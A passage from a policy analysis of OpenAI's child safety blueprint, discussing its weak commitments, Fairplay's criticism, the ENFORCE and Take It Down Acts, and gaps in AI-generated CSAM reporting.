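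When a mainstream service refuses a request, some users will look for another tool. Nobody has measured how many, but the share is probably lower among curious teenagers than among committed offenders. Young people in Thorn's survey had found nudify tools through app stores, search engines and social networks. Those platforms could make the tools harder to find, but OpenAI's recommendations don't include this.

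### Reception and adoption

The attorneys general who welcomed the blueprint warned that "the strength of any voluntary framework depends on the specificity of its commitments" and on companies' willingness to be held accountable. By that standard the blueprint is weak. It gives no deadlines or targets, and many of its recommendations apply only "where feasible" or "where available". It also describes what providers in general should do, without listing what OpenAI will change.

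Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, is harsher in its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026). Its head, Josh Golin, calls the proposals "half-measures" meant to quiet public anger. He objects that they ignore other harms, including suicide and children's sexual role-play with chatbots, and tells OpenAI to "get out of the way" of state bills on chatbots.

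The blueprint is about sexual exploitation, so it can reasonably leave out suicide, but it should have covered sexual role-play with children. Golin's statement includes no evidence that OpenAI has obstructed legislation, though the company clearly has an interest in which bills pass.

Little of the blueprint had become American law by late summer 2026. The ENFORCE Act, a federal bill to increase penalties for AI-generated CSAM, passed the Senate in December 2025, before OpenAI published its proposals, and was still pending in the House in August. Thorn's *The ENFORCE Act* explains that the bill would also let prosecutors charge people who make AI-altered CSAM without intending to share it. Another federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it protects only real people. Federal law still had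 no safe harbour for testing.

The two best-documented improvements in reporting, Amazon's retraction and xAI's fuller reports, came after questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee or its chairman. That timing supports the attorneys general in their doubts about voluntary standards.

OpenAI could adopt some of its own proposals without waiting for anyone else. But its figures for January to June 2026, a period that ended almost three months after the blueprint came out, still give only the number of reports and pieces of content. They don't show how many files staff had classed as confirmed, suspected or unknown AI material.
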